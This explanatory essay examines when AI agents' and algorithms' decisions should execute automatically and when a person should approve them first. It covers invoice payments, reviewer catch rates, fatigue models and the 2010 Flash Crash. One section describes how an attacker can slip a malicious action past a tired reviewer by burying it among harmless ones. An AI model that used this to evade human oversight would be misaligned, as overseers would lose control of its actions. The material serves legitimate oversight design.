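# When machine-generated decisions should execute automatically and when a person should approve them first

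## What lies between full automation and human sign-off?

Computer systems now make many decisions that people used to make, such as whether to sell a share, stop a benefit payment or brake a car. Some of these decisions take effect as soon as the system makes them, which is called automatic execution. Others take effect only once a person has approved each one, which is called ratification (in offices, usually "sign-off" or "approval"). Several arrangements lie between the two, and they differ mainly in what a person has to do and what happens if that person does nothing.

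Engineers in aviation and the control of remote vehicles have argued for decades over these arrangements, which now also matter for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. For example, it might search a mailbox, fill in a web form, and choose its next step from the result. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no settled definition. They quote OpenAI's definition, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, and Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

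### One invoice under five regimes

Suppose a packaging supplier emails a company an invoice for $4,800, due on Friday. An AI agent with access to the company's mailbox and accounts reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and proposes to pay. Companies have begun to give agents this work. In October 2026, the payment firms BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a live pilot in which agents start and complete invoice payments through suppliers' web portals (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*).

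In the most cautious regime, the agent only gives advice. It recommends the payment, and the finance manager logs in to the bank and makes it herself. If she is away, the payment doesn't go out. The company can enforce this simply by giving the agent no payment tool.

Under ratification, the agent fills in the payment and the manager presses a button to release it. She does less work than before, but if she never answers, the supplier doesn't get paid. With AI agents, the request usually takes the form of a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action.

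Delayed execution reverses the default. The agent schedules the payment for, say, five o'clock tomorrow and notifies the manager, and the payment goes through unless she vetoes it before then.

The company could also let the agent pay at once within hard limits. A hard limit is a rule that software enforces and that the person at the screen cannot override. Here the rules might forbid any payment above $5,000, any payment to an unfamiliar bank account, and any payment without a purchase order. The packaging invoice passes all of these and the money leaves immediately; an invoice for $5,200 would get no further. (A circuit breaker, which halts all activity when some measured quantity such as the day's total crosses a threshold, is a close relative.)

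Finally, the agent could pay immediately, whatever the amount, and the manager could review the log on Monday. By then she could not stop the payment, but she could ask the supplier for a refund or change the agent's instructions for next time.

| Regime | Who must act for the payment to happen | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A person, who makes the payment | No payment |
| Ratification | A person, who approves the payment that the agent has prepared | No payment |
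| Delayed execution | Only the agent, provided nobody vetoes the payment in time | The payment goes out |
| Automatic execution within hard limits | Only the agent, provided the limits allow the payment | The payment goes out if it is inside the limits, and otherwise does not |
| Automatic execution with review afterwards | Only the agent | The payment goes out and stands |

Under both ratification and delayed execution, a manager may see the same invoice with the same agent's summary, and she can stop the payment. The two differ when she doesn't respond, perhaps because she is on holiday or the notification went to her spam folder. Ratification blocks the payment until she approves it, so a genuine supplier has to wait and may charge a late fee. Under delayed execution the payment goes through, and if the invoice was forged, the forger gets the money. Whoever chooses the default is therefore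 choosing which of these mistakes the company will make when nobody responds. The veto period also has to be long enough for someone to object, and one that runs from Friday evening to Sunday evening gives an office that closes at weekends no real chance to do so.

A single product can combine automatic execution with human ratification. In July 2026, Payouts.com launched a set of finance agents that read invoices, match them against purchase orders and execute payouts. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the agents request human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. If such a request holds the payment until someone answers, then under a $5,000 limit the software would pay a $4,800 invoice automatically but wait for a person to ratify a $5,200 one.

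### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

The regimes so far concern only the last step of the process, when money moves. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also covers the steps before it. It divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. A designer can automate each function in a system to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

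With the invoice, acquiring information means opening the email and extracting the amount, the due date and the supplier's bank details. Analysing it means comparing the invoice with the purchase order and checking whether the company has already paid. A person or a machine then chooses between paying now, paying on Friday and disputing the bill. Implementation means making the transfer.

A company could fully automate the first two functions and leave the other two to the manager, which is the advice-only regime. Another company could have a clerk open paper envelopes and type in the figures, then let software choose the payment date and send the money without further human involvement. This second company combines manual intake with automatic execution, so no single level describes how automated it is.

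The BILL pilot splits the work at another point. The buyer approves the invoice and the agent then makes the payment, according to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents*. This falls between an agent paying bills on its own and a person approving every step. The person approves that the company owes the money, but the agent still has to navigate the supplier's portal. If it made a mistake there after the approval, such as paying the wrong one of two open invoices, the approval would not cover it.

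Errors can also occur before the approval stage. Under ratification, a person can make the final decision while a machine controls the information she sees. Suppose the agent misreads one digit of the bank account number at the first stage, then gives the manager a summary listing the supplier, the amount and the purchase order, marked "ready to pay". She approves the payment, but everything she knows about it came from the two automated stages before hers, so she can't notice the wrong digit unless she opens the original invoice.

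Parasuraman and his co-authors judge a design mainly by its effect on human performance, because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. Their secondary criteria are reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They do not propose automating as many of the four functions as possible.

### The ten levels, and what is wrong with them

An older and better-known description puts the whole range on a single scale. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Later writers restated the scale many times, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, printed a version in its 2003 design standard for human factors. The list below gives each level in plain words, with the nearest of the five regimes beside it.

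| Level | What the system does | Nearest regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the person does everything | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advice only |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice only |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice only |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Ratification |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Delayed execution |
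| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Automatic execution |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Automatic execution |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the system's own rules call for it | Automatic execution |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | Automatic execution |

The scale treats approval and veto as different levels, a distinction people often blur when they talk about "a human in the loop". The top four levels all involve automatic execution but differ in what the person learns afterwards, which matters for any later review. At level 7 the finance manager receives a notice of each payment, while at level 8 she is told only if she asks.

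Hard limits have no level of their own because each level describes how a system handles a decision, while a limit determines which decisions it handles that way. The company with the $5,000 rule might operate at level 7 below that figure and at level 5 above it. The FAA's standard comes closer to describing such limits in the text around its list, which mentions automation that performs a task when pre-specified conditions hold. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the standard advises designers to let automation do no more than suggest a preferred option, which is level 4, one level below ratification.

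The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a more basic objection, that the ten levels put automation and human control on a single line, so a designer who wants more of one must accept less of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) reprints the levels with a caption calling them "mind-limiting". He finds the same assumption in the car industry's levels of driving automation. He also notes that in 2000 Sheridan expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

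His alternative has two axes, one for the degree of automation and one for the degree of human control, so a system can be high on both. His examples include elevators and cameras, which do nearly all the work while their users still control the result. An airbag is high on automation and low on control because nobody has time to intervene in a crash, while playing the piano is low on automation and high on control. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. The axes also distinguish two kinds of failure, which a more recent survey, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), restates as over-automation and over-control.

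The second axis helps distinguish between two companies that both let an agent pay invoices automatically. In one, the agent pays whatever looks valid, and nobody can easily find out what it paid. In the other, the manager sets the limits, sees each payment as it leaves and can stop the agent with one click. Payment is fully automated at both companies, but the second company's manager has more control than the first's. The ten-level scale covers only part of that difference, the notice she gets after each payment.

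But the objection does not remove the trade-off for a single payment. Whatever the interface, this $4,800 either can leave the account without further human action or it can't. Shneiderman uses "control" to mean control over the system's goals, limits and off-switch, while the middle of the old scale concerns control over one decision. A company can have plenty of the first kind while giving up the second, so it helps to know which kind someone means when they promise that humans remain in control. Shneiderman is also a little hard on the four-stage model. He takes its underlying message to be that full automation is the goal, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the paper that presents the model makes the effect on people its primary test.

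### From single decisions to whole tasks

One request to an AI agent can set off dozens of actions, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role the user plays over a whole task. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, has adopted these five levels and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank.

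Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended if its task is simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools the agent can use. An agent that can use only a calculator can run unsupervised with little risk.

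When a person has the role of approver, an agent may still execute some actions automatically and hold only others for approval. A finance manager in this role might find that the agent has paid forty invoices automatically and held two for her to approve. The outcome then depends on how the agent decided which invoices needed her approval. In Feng's example, the user can specify before the task begins which actions will need approval. The paper lists as an open question how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action that nobody specified.

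### Approving an action and authorising a class of actions

People say "the user approved it" about two very different acts. When the manager approves the packaging invoice, she knows the supplier, the amount and the date. She doesn't know these details for any particular payment when she tells the agent to pay, until the end of the year, any packaging invoice under $5,000 that matches a purchase order.

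The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical specification for purchases by AI agents, distinguishes approval of a specific purchase from permission given in advance. In one version, a "Cart Mandate" records the user's explicit authorisation of the exact items in a cart, while an "Intent Mandate" records the conditions under which the agent may buy something later, typically when the user is absent. Both documents are cryptographically signed so that tampering can be detected. A newer version of AP2 describes how a purchase works when the user delegates the shopping and leaves. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant, the merchant produces a signed checkout and requires a mandate, and the agent selects an existing "open" mandate whose constraints fit the purchase.

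When a manager authorises a class of payments, nobody has to decide whether each payment is a good idea, but something has to determine whether it falls inside the class. AP2 does not specify how the agent selects a mandate, although it does give the parties duties of verification. If separate software checks a numerical ceiling, the boundary of the class is a hard limit. If the manager has only written "only pay our regular suppliers" in the agent's instructions, the agent interprets the boundary itself, and a misinterpretation can lead it to make payments the manager didn't authorise. Even a correctly defined class can admit a bad payment. For example, a forged invoice for $4,800 that quotes a genuine purchase order satisfies every condition the manager set.

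Some approvals fall between approving each action and authorising a whole class of them. If a manager selects all forty invoices in a list and clicks "approve" once, she has formally approved forty payments, because the software showed her each one. How much this differs from authorising a class of payments depends on whether she read the list.

### Sign-off that changes the outcome and sign-off that records it

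Approval also helps establish afterwards who agreed to what. Under the current AP2 specification, the parties can use the checkout and payment mandates as evidence in a dispute. A single signature can serve both purposes, as when the manager's click releases the $4,800 and records that she released it.

A sign-off gives a person no control over a decision if it comes too late or if refusing it would change nothing. When the manager signs a list at the end of the month of everything the agent has paid, her signature may still satisfy an auditor and may settle who answers for a loss, but refusing to sign would not bring the money back from the suppliers. Signing before the payment also gives her no control if the software sends the money whichever button she presses, or if her instructions are to approve whatever the agent has checked. Feng and colleagues worry about a less visible version,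 "rubber stamping", in which a user who is free to refuse no longer checks what they approve. A company can tell which kind of sign-off it has by asking what would happen to the next payment if the manager said no.

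## When is a human approval worth its cost?

Asking a manager for approval may not be worthwhile, even if she is free to say no. She might miss most of the bad actions she reviews, or the actions might do so little harm that her time costs more than the mistakes. A company can compare the loss her approval prevents with its cost.

### The rule, term by term

Suppose the company with the invoice agent has a second agent that cleans up its customer database, and this agent proposes deleting a batch of accounts that look like duplicates. Let p be the chance that the batch is wrong, here one in a thousand. Let U be the unrecoverable loss from a wrong batch, meaning the harm that nobody can undo or compensate. If deleting live customers' accounts would lose the company $50,000 in orders, then U is $50,000, and the expected loss without review is p × U, or $50 a batch.

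A reviewer removes only part of that $50. Her catch rate, d, is the share of wrong batches she stops, so her review saves p × d × U on average.

Each review costs c, which covers her time and the delay, say $4. She will also reject some good batches. If a good batch is worth B = $200 in saved staff time and her false-block rate, f, is 1%, these rejections cost (1 − p) × f × B, or just under $2 a batch. Approval therefore pays when

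p × d × U > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The reviewer's check costs about $6. If she catches 60% of wrong batches, it saves $30, so the company should ask her. If she catches 5%, it saves $2.50, so the company would do better to let the agent delete accounts without her. For the same agent, batch and possible harm, she has to catch at least 12% of wrong batches to be worth asking.

A catch rate of 5% is plausible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which people reviewing a coding agent's commands stopped about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

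The inequality only compares approval with automatic execution, and sometimes both are bad options. The table gives the average net value of a batch under each regime, first at the original error rate and then at ten times that rate.

| Chance that the batch is wrong | Automatic execution | Approval, 60% catch rate | Approval, 5% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $150 | $174 | $146 |
| 1% | −$302 | −$8 | −$283 |

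In the second row, approval is better than automatic execution whichever reviewer does it, but the company still loses money. It should take the delete tool away from the agent or make deletion less harmful.

### What an undo function changes

If the company keeps a backup and can restore deleted accounts, U falls. With the better reviewer and the original error rate, approval costs more than it saves once U drops below about $10,000. An undo function that works four times out of five lowers U to about that level. One that works 95% of the time leaves an expected unrecoverable loss of $2,500 for each wrong batch, so a review that costs $6 saves only $1.50.

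This is a strong argument for spending money on backups before reviewers, but errors are often harder to undo than they seem. Someone has to notice the error while the backup still exists. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also lists, among the problems of long-running agents, external effects that remain after the system has been restored to an earlier state. Restoring the database doesn't recall the emails telling customers that their accounts have closed, so U has to include whatever those emails cost.

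For the same reason, a single approval policy for everything an agent does is wasteful. When Anthropic graded the harm in its users' sessions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file was at the bottom of the scale, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Almost no error rate would be high enough to justify a $4 review before an agent overwrites a scratch file.

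### Earlier versions of the calculation

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used a calculation of this kind to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires each candidate's probabilities of a miss and a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. In the notation above, a check has an expected cost of p × (1 − d) × U + (1 − p) × f × B + c, and the company should choose the candidate with the lowest total. The approval rule is the case in which the only alternative to a person is no check.

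A second precursor comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a classifier that can decline to answer, such as a machine that reads handwritten digits and passes illegible ones to a clerk. The classifier should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and an abstention. Later papers, such as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit Chow with this cost-based model.

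If the reviewer catches every error (d = 1) and blocks no good batches (f = 0), approval is worth its cost when p is greater than c/U, which is $4/$50,000, or one in 12,500. For a reviewer who catches 5% of errors and blocks 1% of good batches, p has to exceed about one in 400. A company that used the first threshold with the second reviewer would send her many batches that weren't worth reviewing.

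Builders of AI agents still overlook whether the person approving an action is likely to spot a problem. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives a typical escalation rule, under which the agent asks a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over budget. All three conditions describe the action rather than the person. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Its agent weighs the expected gain from a clarifying question against the burden on the user, so the stakes directly affect whether it asks. For approvals, that expected gain would have to include the chance that the user spots the problem.

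### Where the numbers come from

Nobody knows p in advance. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and calculates how much evidence the worker needs before stopping. In its example, it takes five minutes on average to find a defect, ten to repair it, and 600 to deal with one that slips through. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.85% of drafts are defective. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that figure, the worker needs 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect. The number required is roughly three divided by the threshold. For the database agent with the better reviewer, approval stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about one in 5,000, so the company would need about 15,000 clean audits to justify dropping it on those grounds. Few companies will have that many, so most will be guessing at p.

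The catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. With κ at five minutes, a one-minute look catches 18% of defects, five minutes catches 63% and ten minutes 86%. A company therefore can't combine a 60% catch rate with the cost of a quick look in the same calculation.

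How long she looks depends on how much she trusts the agent. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but the model supports leaning towards suspicion. In the example, overestimating an agent's reliability tenfold wastes up to 33.5 minutes a task, including later clean-up, while underestimating it tenfold wastes about seven.

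### When the same error repeats

So far, each action has carried a separate risk. A software fault is worse because it can repeat the same error until someone stops it. Suppose a change in invoice format makes the payment agent overpay every supplier by $500 that the company never recovers, and the agent pays 40 invoices an hour. With p at one in a thousand, even the better reviewer would save only 30 cents per invoice on average, so under the rule, payment should be automatic. But if the fault starts at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the company loses $1.28 million.

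The relevant quantity is exposure, the loss that builds up before someone or something stops the faulty system:

exposure = loss per unit of time × time to stop

In this case, the loss is $20,000 an hour for 64 hours, or $1.28 million. A circuit breaker that halted payments after six minutes would cut the loss to $2,000 without anyone having to approve invoices.

Approval can also limit exposure if someone switches the agent off once the first error is caught. If a reviewer has an independent chance d of catching each bad invoice, then on average (1 − d)/d bad invoices get past her before she catches one. That is less than one invoice at a 60% catch rate and 19 at 5%, so even the poor reviewer would stop the agent after half an hour and $9,500 in errors. Checking a random one in twenty invoices at a 60% catch rate would stop it after about 32 errors, or $16,000, for a twentieth of the reviewing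 cost.

However, these figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the approval screen doesn't show the field that the agent misread, the reviewer will miss the error on the fortieth invoice for the same reason as on the first, and the fault will continue until something else stops it.

### A person behind an automatic check

Companies increasingly put an automatic check before the human reviewer, which changes the value of her review. If a share p of all actions are wrong and the check stops a share a of those, only p × (1 − a) of all actions are wrong and still reach her. The value of her review then depends on how many of these she catches, and that rate may be very different from her overall catch rate.

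Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a medical example in which software marks suspicious features on breast X-rays and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They use illustrative numbers, with orders of magnitude they considered realistic. Of the cancers, 90% are easy to see and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. When the software misses a cancer, the reader still catches 82% of the easy ones but only 10% of the difficult ones. In this example, the reader catches 81% of all cancers but only 54% of those the software missed, because the cancers the software misses tend to be harder for the reader to detect too.

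The example also shows where to improve the software. Making it ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because the reader was already catching most of them. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers the rate to 17.1%, even though only a tenth of the cancers are difficult.

Anthropic's test suggests that coding agents have the same problem. Its automatic check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the human reviewers stopped six of them, fewer than half as many as their overall catch rate would predict. In the database example, a check that stops 89% of wrong batches, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, would reduce the expected loss from $50 to $5.50 a batch. Even if a reviewer then caught every remaining error, with the same cost and false-block rate as before, she wouldn't save enough to cover her $6. She could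 be worth having if U were much larger, or if she checked something the software can't, such as whether the customer has just phoned.

How the company tunes the automatic check also matters. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic alarm and a human monitor as two partly correlated detectors and found that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best for the pair.

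### Attention runs out

The rule ignores the effect of each request on the others. Requests compete for the same reviewer's attention, so asking about one action can lower the reviewer's catch rate on the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studies the consequences by combining real risk scores with a simulated reviewer.

Turan wrote 125 deliberately hard examples of actions that a coding agent might take. They included ordinary but debatable steps such as installing a package, disguised attacks, and commands that look alarming but are harmless. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should never run. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action that scored above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer. The penalty was 50 points for letting a forbidden action run, 5 for letting an action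 that needed approval run without it, and 1 for sending a safe action to the reviewer.

With a tireless reviewer, the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by flagging nearly all of the safe ones too. Turan then made the reviewer tire. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, after which her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, her reliability is 50% at the 50th request and reaches the floor at the 65th.

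| Requests before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating every action to a reviewer let more dangerous actions through than escalating fewer. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions.

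Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. He measured no people, and the three "reviewers" who agreed only moderately about what was risky were language models playing roles. Two-thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so 64% isn't a suitable target. He credits the fatigue model to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system trained to divide image-classification tasks between an AI and an expert whose accuracy first improves and then declines with workload. Those experts were also simulated. Anthropic's test provides evidence from real people that catch rates fall as prompts accumulate, but the rates started much lower than that of Turan's perfect fresh reviewer, and the test doesn't establish the shape of the curve.

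Even so, the argument holds if the catch rate falls at all as requests are added. Suppose the database reviewer handles 60 batches a day and catches 60% of errors, and her employer adds 40 trivial requests that lower her catch rate to 40%. The expected loss over the 60 batches rises by $600 a day. Each trivial request therefore costs $15 in missed errors elsewhere, on top of the $4 for her time, and evaluating each request separately leaves out that $15.

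Requests also delay one another, even when nobody gets tired. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person, who always answers correctly but isn't always available. They proved that no ranking computed for each agent separately gives the best order for answering questions. Their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, cut average costs by 18–31% compared with three common rules. The agents were asking for missing information rather than approval, but approval requests would join the same queue.

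One remedy is to stop sending every doubtful action to a person. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard that sorts each action into execute, ask or refuse, so that stopping a plainly harmful command never depends on a tired reviewer. Guards and agents that can identify which of their own actions are doubtful need less human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

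### Waiting before an irreversible step

Delay can also be valuable before an irreversible action, because it leaves time to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea for decisions about natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In an example from OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a government can convert a forest to farmland now or decide later, when it will know more about what the forest is worth. If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it brings 320 and converting it later brings 140. If not, keeping it brings 60 and converting it later brings 140. A government that waits can keep the forest in the first case and convert it in the second, a choice it loses if it clears the forest today.

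Option value is the gain from being able to choose after learning more. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this value is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. However, postponing a decision gains nothing if no new information will arrive.

The batches with a 1% chance of being wrong lost money under both automatic execution and approval. Suppose the agent instead hides the accounts for a week before deleting them, and every live customer complains within that week when they can't log in. If hiding the accounts costs an average of $14 a batch, including the annoyance to those customers, a batch is worth about $184. The wait makes the deletion worthwhile because the complaints provide information that neither the agent nor the reviewer had. Waiting a week with the accounts still visible and nobody checking anything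 would only postpone the loss.

Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. The OECD's example is global warming, where damage builds up while governments wait for better evidence. Similarly, if an agent has to wait for approval before blocking a stolen payment card, the thief has more time to spend.

### Rights and legitimacy

Some people would reject the whole calculation for certain decisions. A benefits office might find that its officers catch only 5% of wrongful terminations and conclude that their approval isn't worth paying for. A claimant could answer that she is entitled to have a person consider her case before she loses her income, however often that person makes mistakes. She could add that an expected-cost rule lets small savings on thousands of other claimants outweigh a serious wrong to her, and that the office chose the value of U without asking her.

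The usual reply is that rights can be treated as constraints. The office first rules out every arrangement that would violate a right, then minimises expected cost among those that remain. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses this structure for AI assistants. The assistant weighs interruptions, questions and losses of privacy against the expected benefit of an action, but no benefit can make up for missing authorisation. If it doesn't know whether the user has authorised an external action, it may ask but must not carry the action out.

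I see no way to derive the constraints from the inequality, so legislatures and courts have to supply them. Some laws do require a person to decide. Even under such a law, the office has to work out how many cases an officer can read properly, because an officer who approves 300 terminations a day satisfies a bare requirement for human approval while giving the claimant very little of what she asked for.

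## Why may trading algorithms act without approval, and what stops them?

Nobody affected by a share order has the kind of claim to a human decision that a benefit claimant might have, so financial markets can choose between human approval and automatic execution largely on cost. They chose automatic execution long ago. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation on high-frequency trading, reports that on an ordinary day in May 2010, traders made about 446,000 trades in a single futures contract, the E-mini S&P 500, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Over a session of six and three-quarter hours, that is about 18 trades a second. If each approval took ten seconds, approving them all would take about 180 people working without a break.

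Having a person approve each order costs a lot and prevents very little loss. The delay could cost more than the reviewers' salaries. At the worst moment of 6 May 2010, the contract's price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, or roughly $900 a contract, so anyone who took 15 seconds to approve an order would have been relying on an outdated price. A single mistaken order usually does little harm because the trader can reverse it at close to the original price.

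People still make the larger decision. A fund manager decides to sell a big holding and picks the software to do it. The software splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and determines when to send each one. The manager has authorised a class of actions, much as a finance manager does when she tells an agent to pay all packaging invoices under $5,000.

The danger is a fault that repeats, as with the agent that overpaid every supplier, because exposure then grows as fast as the software runs. Markets have therefore focused mostly on limits that automatically stop bad orders or halt trading.

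### Limits on an order, a stock and the whole market

In the United States, the limits apply at several points between a broker's computer and the market as a whole.

| Limit | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's pre-trade limits | An order is too large, too far from the market price or a likely duplicate, or would exceed a credit or capital threshold | The broker's software rejects the order |
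| Limit Up-Limit Down | A trade in one stock would fall outside a price band | The trade cannot happen, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time of day | Trading stops until the next day |

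The Limit Up-Limit Down band moves with the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. It normally extends 5% either side of that average for large companies and 10% for most others. The rule blocks trades at prices outside the band while trading inside it continues. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses.

Regulators have changed the market-wide thresholds repeatedly, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA and advisers from trading firms. The exchanges introduced the halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, and at first set the thresholds in index points. As share prices rose, smaller percentage falls were enough to trigger a halt. The first halt, in October 1997, came when the Dow was down only 4.54%, and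 a second closed the market for the day when it was down about 7%.

The industry decided that these halts had been unnecessary and raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 a fall of about 9% triggered none of them, so in 2012 the exchanges moved to today's levels. Each change was a tradeoff between missing crashes and halting trading unnecessarily. The earlier points-based limits had also become too strict without anyone changing them, as a $5,000 payment limit could after some years of inflation.

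### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The crash that did not reach the 10% threshold began with a sale of futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the joint investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

Markets were already nervous about European government debt that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began using software to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the software to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

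High-frequency trading firms, which trade rapidly and hold little for long, were probably among the first buyers. At 2:41 they began reselling contracts, and volume rose. The fund's software responded to the extra volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

By 2:45 the high-frequency firms were mostly trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The value of buy orders waiting in the market had dropped to less than 1% of that morning's level when the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

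At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), a futures-industry training body, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order could execute. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

The fund company had made a sale this large within the previous year. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. Staff had entered some of the earlier orders by hand, but the company had also used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, so human judgement may not explain the slower pace. A price floor or a minimum duration could have slowed the May program too, without anyone approving its orders.

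The sale also can't explain the crash by itself. The software had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so over the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The market could absorb even faster selling once buyers had returned. In a statement titled *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

The five-second pause applied only to the futures contract, and individual stocks had a separate crisis. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices had moved past preset thresholds, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to continue. Some firms withdrew, while others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

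With so few buyers left, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny or $100,000. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many firms paused at once, they removed the buyers that everyone else needed. This weakness of private circuit breakers is a reason for exchanges to coordinate halts.

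The exchanges and FINRA cancelled the most extreme trades after the market closed, which reduced permanent losses, but a trader who had sold at 50% below the earlier price got no relief. Within weeks, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for any large stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes. Limit Up-Limit Down later replaced that rule.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Market-wide rules do little to stop a single firm's software from repeatedly placing orders that nobody wants. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in a morning.

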